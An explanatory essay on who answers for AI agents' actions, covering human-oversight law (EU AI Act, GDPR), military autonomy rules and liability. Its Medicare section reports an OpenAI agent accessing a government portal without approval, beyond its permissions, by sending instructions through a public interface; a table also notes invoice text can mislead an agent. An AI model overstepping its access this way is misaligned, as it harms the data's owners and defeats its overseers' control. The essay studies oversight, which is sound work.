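In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a poor algorithm, because officials can point to the person who supposedly checks it. Responsibility then moves from the officials who chose the algorithm and the company that sold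 it to the front-line worker who uses it.

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that give predictions or advice, such as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The reviewer of an agent's actions has a similar job and often less time. But his evidence doesn't rule out effective human review. A clerk who knows the suppliers, sees the old and new bank details together and can hold a payment without getting into trouble has real control, so it is reasonable to hold that clerk accountable for a careless approval.

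### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on the subject. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing whether people qualify for credit. Paying a firm's invoices isn't in this category, but the invoice agent can still illustrate each clause. A provider is the company that develops the system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

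| Paragraph | Requirement | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The approval screen puts the invoice, the order and the account history side by side |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | It covers a freelancer whom the agent wrongly labels a fraudster more clearly than the firm's own losses |
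| 3 | Oversight fits the risk, the autonomy and the context. The provider builds it in, specifies it for the deployer to carry out, or both | The developer adds a way to hold payments, and the firm provides someone to review them |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice and deal with anomalies | The clerk knows that text in an invoice can mislead the agent |
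| 4(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | The firm tells the clerk how often past approvals were wrong |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The clerk knows whether "matched" means that the goods arrived or only that the order numbers agree |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clerk can refuse a payment without a manager's permission |
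| 4(e) | They can intervene or stop the system, which then halts in a safe state | A stop button holds every unsent payment |
| 5 | In remote biometric identification, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control | Two people confirm every new bank account |

Only paragraph 5 requires people to approve individual results. The rest of the article requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system. That can fit an agent that acts without approval while a well-informed person observes it, as well as one that must wait for approval. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The manager with 30 seconds per payment might have all three but too little time to check each payment properly.

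Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias without checking whether the warning helps, and research on complacency suggests it may not help much. Paragraph 1 does require "effective" oversight, so a regulator could ask for evidence, but courts haven't yet settled what counts as effective.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has passed an amendment postponing them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

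Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 might apply if the agent refused to pay a self-employed designer whose rent depended on the money. It wouldn't cover a dispute with a large packaging company, because the right belongs to people.

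The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person who clicks "approve", and European authorities have tried to close that loophole. Official guidelines from 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in removing drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it, so a person's approval at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the law.

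### Human judgment over the use of force

Military rules must also address this question when the action can kill someone. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

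Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. A person doesn't have to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them, though some systems, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt. Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war. The directive therefore places much of the accountability on decisions made before the weapon is activated. Critics object to the word "appropriate", which leaves the department to decide how much judgment is enough.

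No treaty yet specifically requires a human to approve a machine's choice of target, though the general law of war still applies. Campaigners have wanted an international treaty on autonomous weapons for years. Around 100 countries supported legally binding rules at the UN talks that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian's coverage. Governments have two years to develop it.

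### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without anyone's approval. Someone had asked the agent, which ran on an internal model, to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, did not learn of the breach for almost three months. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on November 23. The dates below are in Australian time.

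| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
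| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| September 19 | By now the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute know |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the Australian government about the breach, including 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

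The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the information it took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI apologised on September 29 and explained that the model had been in training and lacked the safeguards of its public products, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports. Kwon, a senior executive, flew to Sydney to answer questions on October 6, while chief executive Sam Altman stayed away, as Pearlman notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company explained itself publicly, but it will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report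 relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and it isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

Criminal law is hard to apply to such cases. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who points out that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. This is close to Matthias's gap, but it concerns guilt for a particular crime, so OpenAI can still be blamed for carelessness. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

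If a person had approved the agent's actions, investigators could have identified who was responsible for the approval, but the outcome might not have been better. The agent got in by sending instructions through the portal's public reporting interface. A reviewer who had asked for research on medical spending might well have approved a request to query Medicare's statistics service. That reviewer could then have been blamed for the consequences of an earlier decision to let a model without the usual safeguards use the internet.

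### Making an institution answer

Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A private firm's board could similarly refuse to launch the invoice agent until a trial with planted invoices showed how many the approvers caught in the time they would have on the job.

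Official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, tells each organisation to make a named executive accountable for the risks of its own AI use. That executive can hire more reviewers, lower the payment limit or switch the agent off, none of which the person at the approval screen can do. The arrangement fails if the executive lacks those powers, because they would then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

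Better logs help establish who decided what. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the records for at least six months. For the €8,400 payment, a useful log would include the documents the agent read, the rules in force and who wrote them, and what the approver saw and for how long. Months later, OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach to one agent's run because it had kept records, although no one had approved anything.

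Logs can fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI made a configuration error while reorganising its software, which caused some of its customers' audit logs to go missing. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company opened an incident only in February, after customers reported the problem. The organisation that holds the logs is also usually the one accountable for what they contain. Services Australia couldn't consult OpenAI's records and depended on the company to come forward.

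Australia's government is considering a legal duty to report such incidents quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome one. The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A review commissioned after the breach suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models engage in harmful conduct. Prosecutors would have to show that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not that anyone intended it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, but this one only asks officials to consider the options, and legislation isn't due until 2027. Walsh doubts fines would be enough for companies this rich and wants the people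 in charge to be criminally liable.

Civil law has done more to make someone pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. However, The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* calls it an open question who is liable for a break-in that no human ordered, partly because several companies may have contributed to it.

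Making the developer liable gives the company best able to change the model a reason to do so, but the developer doesn't control everything. If the agent ignored a clear rule against new accounts, it seems right for the developer to pay. If the firm never wrote the rule, or gave its manager 30 seconds to check each payment, the firm is more at fault. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after December 9, 2026, let injured people claim without proving negligence, but they exclude purely financial losses and claims by businesses, so the invoice firm would have to rely on its contract with the developer. Software contracts often cap compensation at a year's fees, so a firm that pays €50 a month for its agent might recover €600 of the €8,400.
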